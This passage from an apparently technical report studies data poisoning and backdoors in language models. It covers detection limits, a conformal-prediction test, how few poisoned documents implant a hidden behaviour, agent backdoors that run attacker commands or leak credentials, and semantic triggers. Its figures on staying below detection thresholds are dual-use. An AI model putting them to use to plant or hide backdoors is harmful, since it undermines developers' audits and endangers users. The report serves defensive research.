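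To pick out most of the poisoned examples, the auditor needs a cut-off that most of them exceed and few clean ones do. About N^(1−q) clean examples exceed a cut-off of √(2q ln N). They are fewer than the N^(1−β) poisoned examples only if q is greater than β, and most poisoned examples exceed the cut-off only if r is greater than q. The boundary is therefore r = β. Below it, according to *Optimality of Graphlet Screening in High Dimensional Variable Selection* (2012), any method makes about as many errors as there are signals to find, so an auditor could do as well by declaring every example clean.

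Finding every poisoned example without flagging any clean one is harder still, because the lowest poisoned score must exceed the highest clean one. *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference* (2014) gives the boundary as r = (1 + √(1 − β))². The table shows the three boundaries for a training set of a million examples, as shifts in standard deviations of the clean scores (own calculations). These values are only a rough guide, because the formulas are exact only as the number of examples goes to infinity.

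| Poisoned examples | Shift needed to know that poison is present | Shift needed to find most of it | Shift needed to find all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 4.8 | 7.4 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 8.3 |
| 316 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 8.6 |

Adding more poisoned examples to a training set makes it easier to detect that the set is poisoned, but harder to remove every poisoned example, because at least one of them is more likely to have an unusually low score.

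With, say, 100 poisoned examples and a shift of 3, an auditor could be confident that the data had been tampered with but unable to repair them. Throwing away the whole training set might then be the only safe option. If the data come from many suppliers, the auditor could instead test each supplier's contribution separately, although each test would use fewer examples.

### Detectors that know less

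Higher criticism needs no knowledge of the poison, but it does need the distribution of clean scores to compute p-values. Pichler and colleagues define four types of detector by how much they know. A Type 3 detector, which is the examiner in the formula 1 − TV, has the training data and knows both P₀ and Pb. A Type 2 detector has the data but knows only P₀. A Type 1 detector has the data and a separate collection of clean examples instead of P₀. A Type 0 detector has the clean examples and the trained model, but not the training data. Each type can do everything that a lower-numbered one can, so a proof that Type 2 detection is impossible also covers Types 1 and 0.

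The goal is a detector that works against every attack, so the measure of success is its worst-case error probability. To keep the problem from being hopeless, the analysis assumes that poisoned examples look very different from clean ones: the total variation distance TV(P₀, Pb) must be at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number such as 0.001. A Type 3 detector benefits greatly from this assumption, but a Type 2 detector may not.

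Let K be the number of different examples that could possibly occur. Pichler and colleagues prove that a Type 2 detector can keep its error probability down to α in every case only if N is at least roughly

√(δK ln(1/2α)).

If K is infinite, no training set is large enough, because for every detector there is some clean distribution and some attack against which it does no better than chance. For finite K, the smallest N that the theorem allows has been calculated for several well-known datasets, with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.001.

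| Dataset | Possible examples (K) | Examples needed, at least | Examples in the actual dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (flower measurements) | about 10^6 | 10^1 | 150 |
| Adult (census records) | about 10^22 | 10^9 | about 49,000 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | about 10^1888 | 10^942 | 60,000 for training |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | about 10^7398 | 10^3697 | 50,000 for training |

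They conclude that trying to design a universal detector is "an exercise in futility", and that a detector has to assume something about the data or the attacker. They add that detection can still work in specific cases.

For small K they have a positive result. The detector counts how often each possible example occurs and raises the alarm if the frequencies are too far from P₀. It keeps the error probability below α whenever

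α > 2K exp(−2Nγ²(1 − δ)²/K²).

With K fixed, this holds once γ is larger than some multiple of 1/√N, so the number of poisoned examples that this detector can miss grows like √N. The multiple is large, though. With only ten possible examples and 1% of the data poisoned, the formula requires about 2.7 million examples to bring the error below 10%. For Iris it requires about 4 × 10^17, while the impossibility theorem requires only about 60 (own calculations). Neither theorem establishes whether a universal detector exists for sample sizes between those two numbers.

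### What the impossibility theorem leaves open

The numbers for MNIST and CIFAR-10 look devastating. How much they matter in practice depends on the attack that the proof uses.

In the proof, all K possible examples are equally likely in clean data. The attacker secretly draws a long list of them at random and takes every poisoned example from that list. The list covers only a small fraction of the possible examples, so Pb is very different from P₀, as the theorem requires. But each poisoned example looks ordinary to a detector that doesn't have the list. The detector's only clue is that examples from the list eventually repeat. As in the birthday problem, repeats become likely only when N approaches the square root of the list's length, which is why the theorem contains a square root.

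The poison in this proof is a random sample of clean data. As long as no example repeats, the whole training set, averaged over the possible lists, has exactly the same distribution as a clean one. A model trained on it therefore has the same distribution as a model trained on clean data, so a backdoor specified in advance would be no more likely to appear than after honest training (own inference). The bound does not include the poisoning rate γ, and the argument works even if the attacker supplies the entire training set.

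The theorem shows that a large total variation distance between clean and poisoned examples is not enough for detection. But its conditions don't require the poison to affect the model, so it doesn't show that harmful poison is as hard to detect. A real attacker has to include something that teaches the model the trigger and the response, and a detector can look for that.

The huge values of K are also misleading because they count every possible arrangement of pixels, and nearly all of these are random noise. Handwritten digits are a tiny fraction of the 10^1888 possible images. Restricting the clean data to realistic images would not by itself make the universal detector work, since there are still far too many realistic images for repeats to occur. The restriction would help a detector that can use the features realistic images share, if the attacker's examples lack those features.

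Pichler and colleagues also give an example in which the poison does change the model. Clean points in a plane belong to two classes, and a classifier learns to separate them. The detector multiplies each point by its class label (+1 or −1), measures the result along one fixed direction and checks whether the measurements have the distribution expected of clean data. The attacker, who knows this direction, flips the labels of half of the 150 training points and moves those points so that their measurements keep the same distribution. The classifier's boundary shifts noticeably, but the detector finds nothing unusual (p = 0.24).

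This is a fair warning against relying on a detector that the attacker can study. A detector that also measured at right angles to the first direction would easily find the poison, because the poisoned points lie about seven standard deviations from the clean ones in that second direction (own calculation). An attacker facing that detector would have to keep both measurements normal. In two dimensions, if the detector checked the measurements jointly, the label-adjusted points would need to have the same distribution as clean ones, and the attacker could not change anything. In data with thousands of dimensions, the defender cannot check everything, and the attacker has much more freedom to alter the data.

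Several results on sparse mixtures suggest that a test can do well with few assumptions about the clean scores. *Non-asymptotic detection of two-component mixtures with unknown means* (2013) gives a test for clean scores that follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean, and the test reaches the same detection boundary as if the mean were known. *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) covers the case where the clean distribution is unknown, and Donoho and Jin's review describes tests of this kind that assume only that the distribution is symmetric.

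Pichler and colleagues prove a similar result for backdoors. If the possible pairs of clean and poisoned distributions are restricted enough for a program to learn the difference from clean examples alone, then a Type 1 detector with enough clean examples does almost as well as a Type 3 detector with complete information. They do not show that real training data meet this condition.

Assuming the wrong clean distribution can make a chance result look much rarer than it is. Donoho and Jin's review applies higher criticism to the activity of 3,571 genes in leukaemia patients. Assuming a normal distribution for genes unrelated to the disease, they calculated that chance would produce a score as high as the one they observed about once in 20,000 times. When they shuffled the data instead, the estimate was about one in 100. Either figure would count as a discovery for most purposes, but an auditor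 who screens thousands of datasets and trusts the first could raise far more false alarms than expected.

### A test that assumes the attack works

One way around the impossibility theorem is to consider only poison that has an effect. Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* that a successful attack on a labelled dataset leaves a detectable mark. Their test uses a method called conformal prediction to compare a suspect training set with one known to be clean.

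Conformal prediction gives a set of plausible labels for an input instead of a single guess. It tries each possible label on the input and calculates the share of known examples that fit the data at least as badly as the input does with that label. The set includes every label for which this share is above a threshold ε. If the input and the known examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − ε.

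The test computes one such set from the clean data and another from the suspect data, and flags the input if the two sets share no label. If both datasets are clean and independent, both sets contain the true label with probability at least (1 − ε)², so the probability of a false alarm is at most 1 − (1 − ε)². This is just under 10% when ε is 0.05.

Esfandiari and colleagues count an attack as effective on an input with the trigger only if the poisoned data leave the attacker's label as the only plausible one and the clean data exclude it. The two sets of plausible labels then have nothing in common. The theorem relies heavily on this definition and gives no guarantee about attacks that change the model's answers less decisively.

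The method was tested on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, with a small coloured patch as the trigger. Each setting used 500 inputs with the patch and 500 without. The results are for ε = 0.05.

| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | Triggered inputs missed | Clean inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.002% | 69% | 48% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 98% | 6.4% | 0% |
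| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 100% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| GTSRB | 0.01% | 88% | 27.5% | 0.16% |
| GTSRB | 1% | 100% | 1.7% | 0% |

Detection improves as the attack becomes more successful, as the theory predicts. The test also did fairly well against Witches' Brew, a subtler attack that makes tiny changes to some training images so that the model misclassifies one particular image, which the attacker leaves unchanged. The attack succeeded in 35 of 100 attempts, and the test had a miss rate of 9% and a false-alarm rate of 3%.

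A poisoning rate of 0.01% is only five images in CIFAR-10, far fewer than √50,000, or about 224. This is consistent with the mixture calculation, because clean images do not contain the patch and χ² is therefore infinite or close to it. Esfandiari and colleagues also chose new images to poison on each pass through the data, so over 200 passes the model could have seen up to 1,000 different poisoned images (own calculation). An attacker who can alter a fixed dataset only once would not have that advantage.

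The test's main limitation is that the defender must already have, among other things, a training set known to be clean. In the experiments, the clean set was the original version of the poisoned one, so the two were identical except for the poison. A company that collects its data from the web has no such original. The bound on false alarms also assumes that the two datasets are independent. Those in the experiments were not, although the measured false alarm rates were well below the bound.

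The defender also needs inputs that contain the trigger. Someone who checks a training set with ordinary inputs will see the two models agree and find nothing, however much poison there is. The method is therefore better suited to screening inputs while a model is in use, when an attacker has to present the trigger to use the backdoor. Even then, it can flag inputs with the trigger when there is no backdoor. On CIFAR-10, it flagged 9.8% of the inputs with a patch when neither training set contained any poison, because no label seemed plausible for them.

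Esfandiari and colleagues leave open how much clean data the test needs. They suggest that some kinds of poison might be detectable without any clean data, and that others might provably require some.

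## How few examples and how little storage a hidden behaviour needs

In a training set of N examples, an attacker can hide roughly √N poisoned ones from a test that counts common features. This helps the attacker only if a model can learn the hidden behaviour from that few examples. Souly and colleagues measured how many poisoned examples language models need to learn such a behaviour.

### The 250-document result

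The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. They used about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter, from 12 billion tokens for the smallest model to 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. Each training set had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through it at random. They ran every combination with three random seeds, for 72 runs in total.

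The hidden behaviour was the gibberish response described earlier. Souly and colleagues found that text was noticeably damaged once perplexity rose by 50. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in every size of model trained with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The large models learned the backdoor at about the same stage of training as the small ones, although they had trained on roughly 20 times more clean text by then.

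In the language-switching experiment, the team resumed training Pythia, an openly published model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point. They varied the share of poisoned examples between 0.1% and 5%, and the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. When whole batches of training data were poisoned, the attack needed more poisoned examples, about four batches or some 4,100 examples (own calculation). Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, however many poisoned examples each update contains.

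They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. In these tests, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. In a language-switching version with GPT-3.5-turbo, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

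The required number of poisoned examples rose slightly with the size of the fine-tuning dataset, roughly as the logarithm of its logarithm. According to the fitted formulas, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds about three poisoned examples for Llama and about five for GPT-3.5-turbo (own calculations). Many other formulas would fit the same data, as Souly and colleagues acknowledge, so these are a poor guide to much larger datasets. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, mattered far more. Lowering it by a factor of 16 raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

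### What later training does to the backdoor

Most models go through several more stages of training before anyone uses them, and a backdoor can fade during those stages. In the Pythia experiments, the backdoor's success rate declined slowly during at least 1,700 further steps on clean data. The speed of the decline varied with the mixture of poison, although every mixture had begun with nearly perfect success. When the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero.

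Clean training can also make a backdoor harder to find. Immediately after poisoning, some Pythia models switched to German in response to strings that resembled the trigger as well as the trigger itself. Further clean training soon stopped the response to similar strings, while the response to the real trigger faded only gradually. A tester who tried approximate triggers would therefore have had a better chance of finding the backdoor before the clean training.

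Souly and colleagues also simulated safety training by showing the poisoned models German questions with English answers. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples cut the attack success rate to below 30%. For Pythia, 2,000 examples cut it to almost zero. These results are encouraging, but the examples directly opposed the hidden response, which a real defender would not know. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* had found that gibberish backdoors survived ordinary safety training when 0.1% of the data was poisoned.

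### How much the number varies

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the hardest test so far of whether a few hundred documents are enough. The team poisoned only the pretraining data, the large body of text a model reads first, and then used clean data to turn the models into agents that issue commands on a computer. The hidden behaviour was to run a command of the attacker's choosing. They counted a test request as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command.

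With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the backdoor survived all the later training. In the model with 4 billion parameters, it succeeded on 92.7% of requests when the trigger was a kind of file path that could appear in an ordinary request, and on 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string. The success rates per attempt were 50.9% and 1.8%. Larger models were more vulnerable. In the smallest model, which had 600 million parameters, the file-path trigger succeeded on only 13.1% of requests.

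That 0.1% was about 500,000 documents (own calculation). With 250 documents, the attack never succeeded in five runs, and with 2,500 it succeeded on at most 1.4% of requests. Even with 50,000, the attack using the rare string succeeded on 20.8% of requests in a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 0.8% in the larger one, which was trained on more clean text. That difference may be due to chance, because each of these smaller doses had only one run per setting and results at the full dose varied widely between seeds.

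Hu and colleagues show that 250 documents is not a general figure. Their finding does not contradict the 250-document result, because they tested a more complicated behaviour and measured it after much more clean training.

Fine-tuning experiments also differ widely in how many poisoned examples they need. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to leak the user's credentials once the date reached a chosen year. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times and counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. It never installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data, but often did with about 1,000 or more. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports more than 90% success with 23 poisoned examples in an attack on an adapter, a small set of extra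 weights trained on top of an existing model.

Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters, rather than their share of the dataset. Their clean datasets differed in size by only a factor of four, so this is weaker evidence than Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, which covered a hundredfold range. They did find that the share affects whether a backdoor stays inactive on ordinary requests. An attacker needs clean examples to teach the model when not to misbehave. When the poisoned examples did not outnumber the clean ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors stayed inactive on at least 98% of ordinary requests, compared with 7 of 27 when they did.

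The number of examples needed also depends on chance. At one setting near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%, with almost identical training losses.

All these numbers refer to documents that reach the training set. An attacker who posts text on the web has to post more, because some of it will be lost when developers collect and filter their data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) developed a method for estimating how much survives and concluded that posting on public discussion pages is a feasible way to poison training data.

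### Why the share matters so little

A model's general quality does depend on the share of bad data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* reports that, at poisoning rates higher than backdoor attacks use, the rise in perplexity on clean text follows a power of the rate. In the simplest smooth models of training, the power is two, so cutting the rate tenfold makes the rise a hundred times smaller. The measured powers were not whole numbers, which the paper attributes to the model learning much of what it knows from rare examples. Either way, a few hundred poisoned documents barely affect the average quality that developers usually monitor.

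A backdoor can escape this dilution because clean data seldom contain the trigger, and training on text without the trigger does not push the model to unlearn its response to it. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) proves a version of this for learners that fit every training example perfectly. Under certain conditions, a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough for a successful attack, however much clean data the learner also has. But that number grows with the complexity of the class of models, and for modern networks it is far too large to explain why 250 is enough.

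Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analyse a much simpler model, a single artificial neuron that separates two overlapping clouds of points. The trigger moves a point by a distance α, and the attacker poisons a share π of one cloud. If the neuron can only draw a straight boundary, the distance needed for a given success rate grows like π^(−1/2) as π shrinks. If it can also learn a curved feature that responds to the trigger, the distance grows like π^(−1/4). Poisoning a hundredth as many points therefore requires a distance ten times larger with the straight boundary, but about 3.2 times larger with the curved feature. In experiments with small image classifiers, networks that learn their own features were also easier to backdoor.

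This explains only part of what Souly and colleagues found. In the neuron model, spreading 250 documents through 260 billion tokens instead of 12 billion would still require a trigger about 2.2 times stronger (own calculation). Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout and it worked equally well, but they also trained larger models on the larger datasets, which may have compensated.

The neuron model suggests that using very little poison makes each poisoned example easier to spot, because the trigger must be stronger. When the number of poisoned examples is fixed, the trigger strength needed grows as a power of N. The shift that a good detector needs grows much more slowly, as the next calculation shows. If real networks behaved like this neuron, poison that was rare enough would have to be conspicuous to work (own inference).

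### Comparing 250 documents with the hiding limit

If training documents average 1,000 tokens, the largest model in Souly and colleagues' experiments read about 260 million documents (N), and √N is about 16,000. The 250 poisoned documents are far fewer than that. If they differed from clean documents only in a common feature, such as being longer than the median document, the false-alarm and miss rates of any test would add up to at least 0.99 (own calculation).

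The poisoned documents would be noticeable in a simple count only if they shared a much rarer feature. If the feature appeared in about one in 4,000 clean documents, a clean training set would contain about 62,500 documents with it, give or take a standard deviation of 250, and the poison would add another 250. Given this shift of one standard deviation, the best test would wrongly flag about 31% of clean training sets and miss about 31% of poisoned ones (own calculation).

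For the normally distributed suspicion scores of the previous section, the boundaries for detecting m poisoned documents and for picking out most of them simplify to

shift needed to know that poison is present ≈ √ln(N/m²),
shift needed to find most of it ≈ √(2 ln(N/m)).

The first formula holds when m lies between N^(1/4) and √N. It is still very close in the last row of the table, a hypothetical larger corpus where m falls slightly below that range. The table applies both formulas to 250 poisoned documents and expresses shifts in standard deviations of the clean scores. The entries are this report's own calculations and assume 1,000 tokens per document.

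| Training tokens | Documents (N) | √N | Shift needed to know that poison is present | Shift needed to find most of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 12 million | 3,500 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 260 billion | 260 million | 16,000 | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| 15 trillion | 15 billion | 120,000 | 3.5 | 6.0 |

If the number of documents an attacker needs is constant, larger training sets favour the attacker. The advantage grows quickly against a detector that counts common features, because the number of poisoned documents that can go undetected rises with √N while the number needed stays at 250. Against a detector with a good score, the advantage grows slowly, since the data in the last row are 1,250 times larger than in the first but the shift needed to tell that poison is present rises only from 2.3 to 3.5.

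Even a shift of 2.9 is a lot to require of a score. At that shift, about half a million clean documents in the 260-million-document set would score higher than a typical poisoned one. The formulas also give only the limit of what is possible, and an auditor would want some margin. With a shift of 4, about 17 poisoned documents would score above 5.5, along with only about five clean ones expected by chance, and that excess would be easy to detect (own calculations).

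This example assumes that the normal curve is accurate for events as rare as one in 50 million, which is unlikely for real documents. A program that measures how predictable a text is could easily pick out the gibberish used as poison in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but the web already contains plenty of garbled text. If one clean document in 10,000 were gibberish, the training set would contain about 26,000 such documents without any attack. Adding 250 poisoned documents would raise the count by about 1.6 standard deviations, and a 1% error in the auditor's estimate of the normal count would be enough to hide the increase (own calculations).

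Poisoned training data can be much less conspicuous than gibberish. Hu and colleagues tried implanting a hidden behaviour with sample conversations that demonstrated it and with ordinary prose that stated the rule as a fact. The prose worked much better, and they argue that it would also be harder to filter out. If so, an attacker can make the poison harder to spot without making it less effective.

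However, the number of poisoned documents makes their attack easier to detect. Their training data had 100 billion tokens, or about 100 million documents on the same assumption, so √N is 10,000. The 500,000 poisoned documents are 50 times that. If they all shared a feature that half of clean documents have, the total count of that feature would be about 50 standard deviations too high (own calculation). Noticing this would require knowing the normal count to better than half a percent, which is difficult because web data change from month to month. Picking out the individual documents would still take a shift of about 3.3.

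A simple hidden behaviour can require far fewer poisoned documents than the square root threshold, while the most complicated one tested so far used far more. Nobody has established the smallest number that behaviour needs. With the file-path trigger, Hu and colleagues tested the largest model on 250 poisoned documents and on the full 500,000, but on no number in between.

### A limit that grows in proportion to the data

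In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify a particular input correctly, no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. This seems at first to contradict the idea that a constant number of poisoned documents is enough. They assume the attacker knows the clean distribution and can remove examples as well as add them.

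The idea is that a random sample of n examples will then usually include a poisoned one, so the learner never gets enough reliable evidence. Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for several simple problems. In one, a learner can already sort examples into k groups and only has to learn which label belongs to each group. This takes a number of clean examples proportional to k, and changing a share of the data proportional to 1/k defeats every defence.

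They also note that an existing defence, Deep Partition Aggregation, comes within a constant factor of the conjectured limit if it has an efficient enough learner. It divides the training data into separate groups, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. For example, if 1,000 examples are enough to train a reliable model, a dataset of 50,000 can train 50 voters. Each poisoned example enters only one group, so 24 of them can corrupt at most 24 votes, and the other 26 still decide the answer. With 100,000 examples and 100 voters, the defence would tolerate 49 poisoned examples (own example).

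The number of poisoned documents that this defence tolerates therefore grows in proportion to N, whereas ordinary training fails at 250 whatever N is. The findings are compatible because they concern different ways of training. Souly and colleagues trained one model on all the data, without limiting the influence of a few documents. Wang and colleagues describe what training designed to resist poison could achieve. They also cite an earlier result that a defence exists whenever the amount of poison grows more slowly than N, which covers a constant 250 documents.

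Such a defence would need 501 separate language models to survive 250 poisoned documents by majority vote. Dividing 260 billion tokens equally among them would give each about 520 million (own calculation). Models trained on so little text would write much worse than one trained on all of it. Training methods that learn more from the same data reduce this problem. For image classifiers, Wang and colleagues altered the training images to get more out of each one. This doubled the number of poisoned examples that the defence could provably withstand on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on GTSRB, with no loss of accuracy.

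The conjecture also addresses a different problem from detection. Its proofs use poison that makes the data look like honest data from a world where another answer is correct, so a learner that doesn't know the truth has no way to choose between the two answers. An auditor who knows the clean distribution does not have this difficulty. If n is 1,000 and N is 100 million, the lethal dose is around 100,000 examples, ten times √N, so such an auditor could notice the attack well before it became impossible to resist (own calculation).

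### Room for a second rule

Besides enough examples, a backdoor needs a model with enough spare capacity to follow the attacker's rule alongside the ordinary one. Manoj and Blum measure this with the memorisation capacity of a learning problem. It is the largest number of separate sets of inputs, all practically never found in clean data, to which the model could give any combination of labels while still classifying clean data correctly.

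If the capacity is zero for the inputs that the attacker's triggers can produce, no backdoor attack of the kind they define can succeed. For example, the capacity is zero for a classifier that separates two classes with a straight boundary through a fixed point, when clean data can appear anywhere in the input space. Any rotation of the boundary would misclassify some clean data, so the classifier cannot also fit a second rule.

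If the capacity is k, an attacker can install k backdoors at once, each with its own trigger. Suppose a linear classifier receives d measurements, but clean data vary in only s independent directions. The classifier's weights in the other d − s directions don't affect its output on clean data, so the capacity is at least d − s. For example, a spam filter might use 100 features of an email, ten of which are always zero in real messages. An attacker could use each of those ten as a separate trigger (own example).

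Capacity can be above zero even when clean data cover every possible input. Manoj and Blum consider classifiers that divide a line into alternating stretches of two classes. If the correct answer changes class once and the model may change up to 11 times, the ten spare changes leave room for five exceptions, because each needs one change to enter and one to leave. The exceptions can be so narrow that clean data have no chance of landing in them (own example, based on their formula).

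Zero capacity is therefore a guarantee for small models matched closely to their data. Language models have billions of parameters and accept any string of characters, including the vast majority that never appear in training. The guarantee is very unlikely to apply to them (own inference).

### How many bits a backdoor takes up

A rough count shows that a simple rule needs few bits. A standard keyboard has about 95 characters, so each character of a trigger takes about 6.6 bits to specify. The six-character trigger in the gibberish experiment takes about 40 bits, and a 31-character trigger of three invented Latin words, which Souly and colleagues used elsewhere, takes about 200. The response adds little if it is something the model can already do, such as writing in German. Allowing 1,000 bits for the whole rule is generous (own calculations).

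Suppose, cautiously, that a model can store one bit per parameter. The model with 600 million parameters could then store 600,000 such rules, and the one with 13 billion could store 13 million. Real networks may encode rules much less compactly, but even if they could store only a thousandth as many, the smallest model would have room for hundreds (own calculations).

The poisoned data also contain far more information than the rule does. One example with the trigger and the response could in principle specify both. Models need 250 examples, and that number changes several-fold with the learning rate, which suggests that the requirement comes from how training works rather than from how much information the model has to store (own inference).

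Experiments on hiding files in networks also found a lot of spare capacity. *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (2023) trained three kinds of network to recognise families of malicious software, then overwrote the least significant bits of their weights. Accuracy hardly changed until the number of overwritten bits reached a clear threshold, then dropped quickly. The paper also describes an earlier experiment, EvilModel, which hid 36.9 megabytes of malicious software in a 178-megabyte image classifier and reduced its accuracy by about 1%. Assuming 32-bit weights, this is about 6.6 hidden bits per weight (own calculation).

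A file hidden like this is not a backdoor in the sense used here, because a separate program has to extract it. The file fills unused space, in digits that have little effect on what the network does, whereas a hidden behaviour has to use digits that change the model's answers on triggered inputs. An owner could probably wipe the file by randomising the last digits of every weight, with little effect on the model, but a backdoor learned in training would probably survive (own inference).

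The square root law would not make storage scarce either. If someone could alter only about √n of a model's n weights without detection, they could still alter around 24,000 in the smallest model and 114,000 in the largest. At one bit per weight, either number is enough to store the 1,000-bit rule (own calculations). The law may not apply to weights, and the later section on planted weight structure covers what an examiner could see in them.

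Storage could limit a hidden behaviour that required knowledge or skills the model otherwise lacked, such as fluency in a language absent from its clean training data. The backdoors in these experiments mostly redirect abilities the model already has, so the main constraint on them is the risk of detection. An attacker who poisons the training data has to include enough examples for the model to learn the rule, but not so many, or such unusual ones, that they no longer pass as clean.

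## Triggers made of ordinary meaning, and training data with no visible sign

An attacker can avoid unusual documents by choosing a trigger that already appears in clean data. A semantic trigger depends on what the input means, so it can be a topic, a style, a date or a situation. For example, a model might disparage a certain politician when asked about them and otherwise behave normally. Clean data already include disparaging text about politicians, so no single document would prove that someone had tampered with the training data.

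The same fact also makes the attack harder. Most clean documents about the politician are not disparaging, and a model trained on them learns to respond normally. With a random string such as `<SUDO>`, there are no clean examples to counteract the poisoned ones.

### What an ordinary trigger costs the attacker

Let p be the share of clean documents that meet the trigger condition, so a training set of N documents contains pN of them. The attacker adds m documents that meet the condition and show the hidden response. If the model reproduces the frequencies it sees, the attack success rate is about

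m/(m + pN).

A 90% success rate therefore requires nine poisoned documents for every clean one that meets the condition. The table applies this ratio to the 260 million documents, at 1,000 tokens each, that the largest model in Souly and colleagues' experiments was trained on. All entries are this report's own calculations.

| Share of clean documents that meet the condition (p) | Number of such documents (pN) | Poisoned documents needed for 90% success | Success rate with only √(pN) poisoned documents |
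|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 260 | 2,300 | 5.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2,600 | 23,000 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26,000 | 230,000 | 0.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 260,000 | 2.3 million | 0.2% |

An examiner who knows which topic to check can count the documents about it. In the first row, a clean training set would contain 260, with a standard deviation of 16, and the attacker adds 2,300, or about 145 standard deviations. The examiner would notice this tenfold increase even with only a rough idea of the normal count. The last column shows what the attacker can achieve by adding just one standard deviation's worth of documents. At that level, the best test has false-alarm and miss rates of about 31% each.

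The mixture calculation gives the same threshold. If the poisoned documents otherwise resemble clean ones on the topic, χ² is 1/p − 1, which is finite but about a million in the first row, so √N/χ is only 16. If the hidden response never occurs in clean data, anyone who knows this could spot the poison from one response, and χ² is infinite again.

A real examiner seldom knows which topic to check. Searching K slices of the data raises the detection threshold, because the largest of K chance surpluses is about √(2 ln K) standard deviations. Equivalently, the log-likelihood ratio has to be larger by about ln K, which is a small penalty. A vocabulary of 100,000 words has about 8 × 10²² combinations of five words, yet if one of those combinations normally occurred in 260 documents, fewer than 200 extra documents would be enough for it to stand out from chance variation in all the others (own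 calculation, assuming independent documents). However, counting that many combinations one by one is computationally infeasible.

The assumption about frequencies can fail in ways that help the attacker. A model that always gives its most likely answer would switch to the hidden response once poisoned documents outnumbered clean ones, which takes just over 260 poisoned documents in the first row. Clean documents that mention the politician without expressing an opinion may also do little to counteract the poisoned ones.

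The assumption fails most clearly when the trigger combines several conditions. If it requires four unrelated conditions, each met by one document in a thousand, the expected number of clean documents that meet all four is 0.0003 (own calculation). Training on clean data will then almost certainly never contradict the backdoor, which gives the attacker the same advantage as a rare string. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes triggers made of one to five ordinary keywords that can appear anywhere in a request. The longer combinations set off the backdoor by accident less often.

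When the trigger is a combination, the attacker must also teach the model not to respond to only part of it, which can take more examples. An examiner who flagged every new combination would flag nearly every long document, as would one who flagged every new sentence (own inference).

### Experiments with dates, topics and file paths

News from after a model's training cutoff is ordinary in meaning but absent from the clean data, so p is zero. In 2024 Sara Price and colleagues trained models with backdoors triggered by headlines from after the cutoff. A tester using only older material would never see the hidden behaviour, but users would see it more often as time passed. Ordinary safety training was effective against these backdoors in the fairly small models they tested.

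*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) compared topic triggers with fixed-token triggers in more than 1,000 evaluations. Topic triggers were generally better at making a model produce criticism of something, and both kinds had trouble making it produce praise. The formula above would predict equal success for praise and criticism, so a model's existing tendencies evidently matter too (own inference). The study does not show how few examples a topic trigger needs, because its attacker controlled all of the fine-tuning and could poison any amount of the data.

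Hu and colleagues' trigger was a family of file paths containing a company's name. It worked equally well on paths absent from the poisoned data. After the first stage of later training, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.0% of requests with new paths and 92.2% of requests with old ones. By contrast, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* reports that a backdoor trained on a single citation of a technical standard did not extend to other citations of the same form, although the researchers had expected it to. The variety of paths in Hu and colleagues' poisoned data may explain the difference (own inference).

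Neither experiment tests the frequency formula, since company-specific file paths and citations of one technical standard are presumably rare in clean text. Reconstructing a varied trigger is also not necessarily harder than installing it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) found this for triggers based on syntax and style.

### Can anyone tell a backdoor from a natural feature?

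An examiner who finds a surplus of documents on some topic still has to decide whether the surplus is an attack. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that this is impossible to determine without assumptions about the clean data or the attack.

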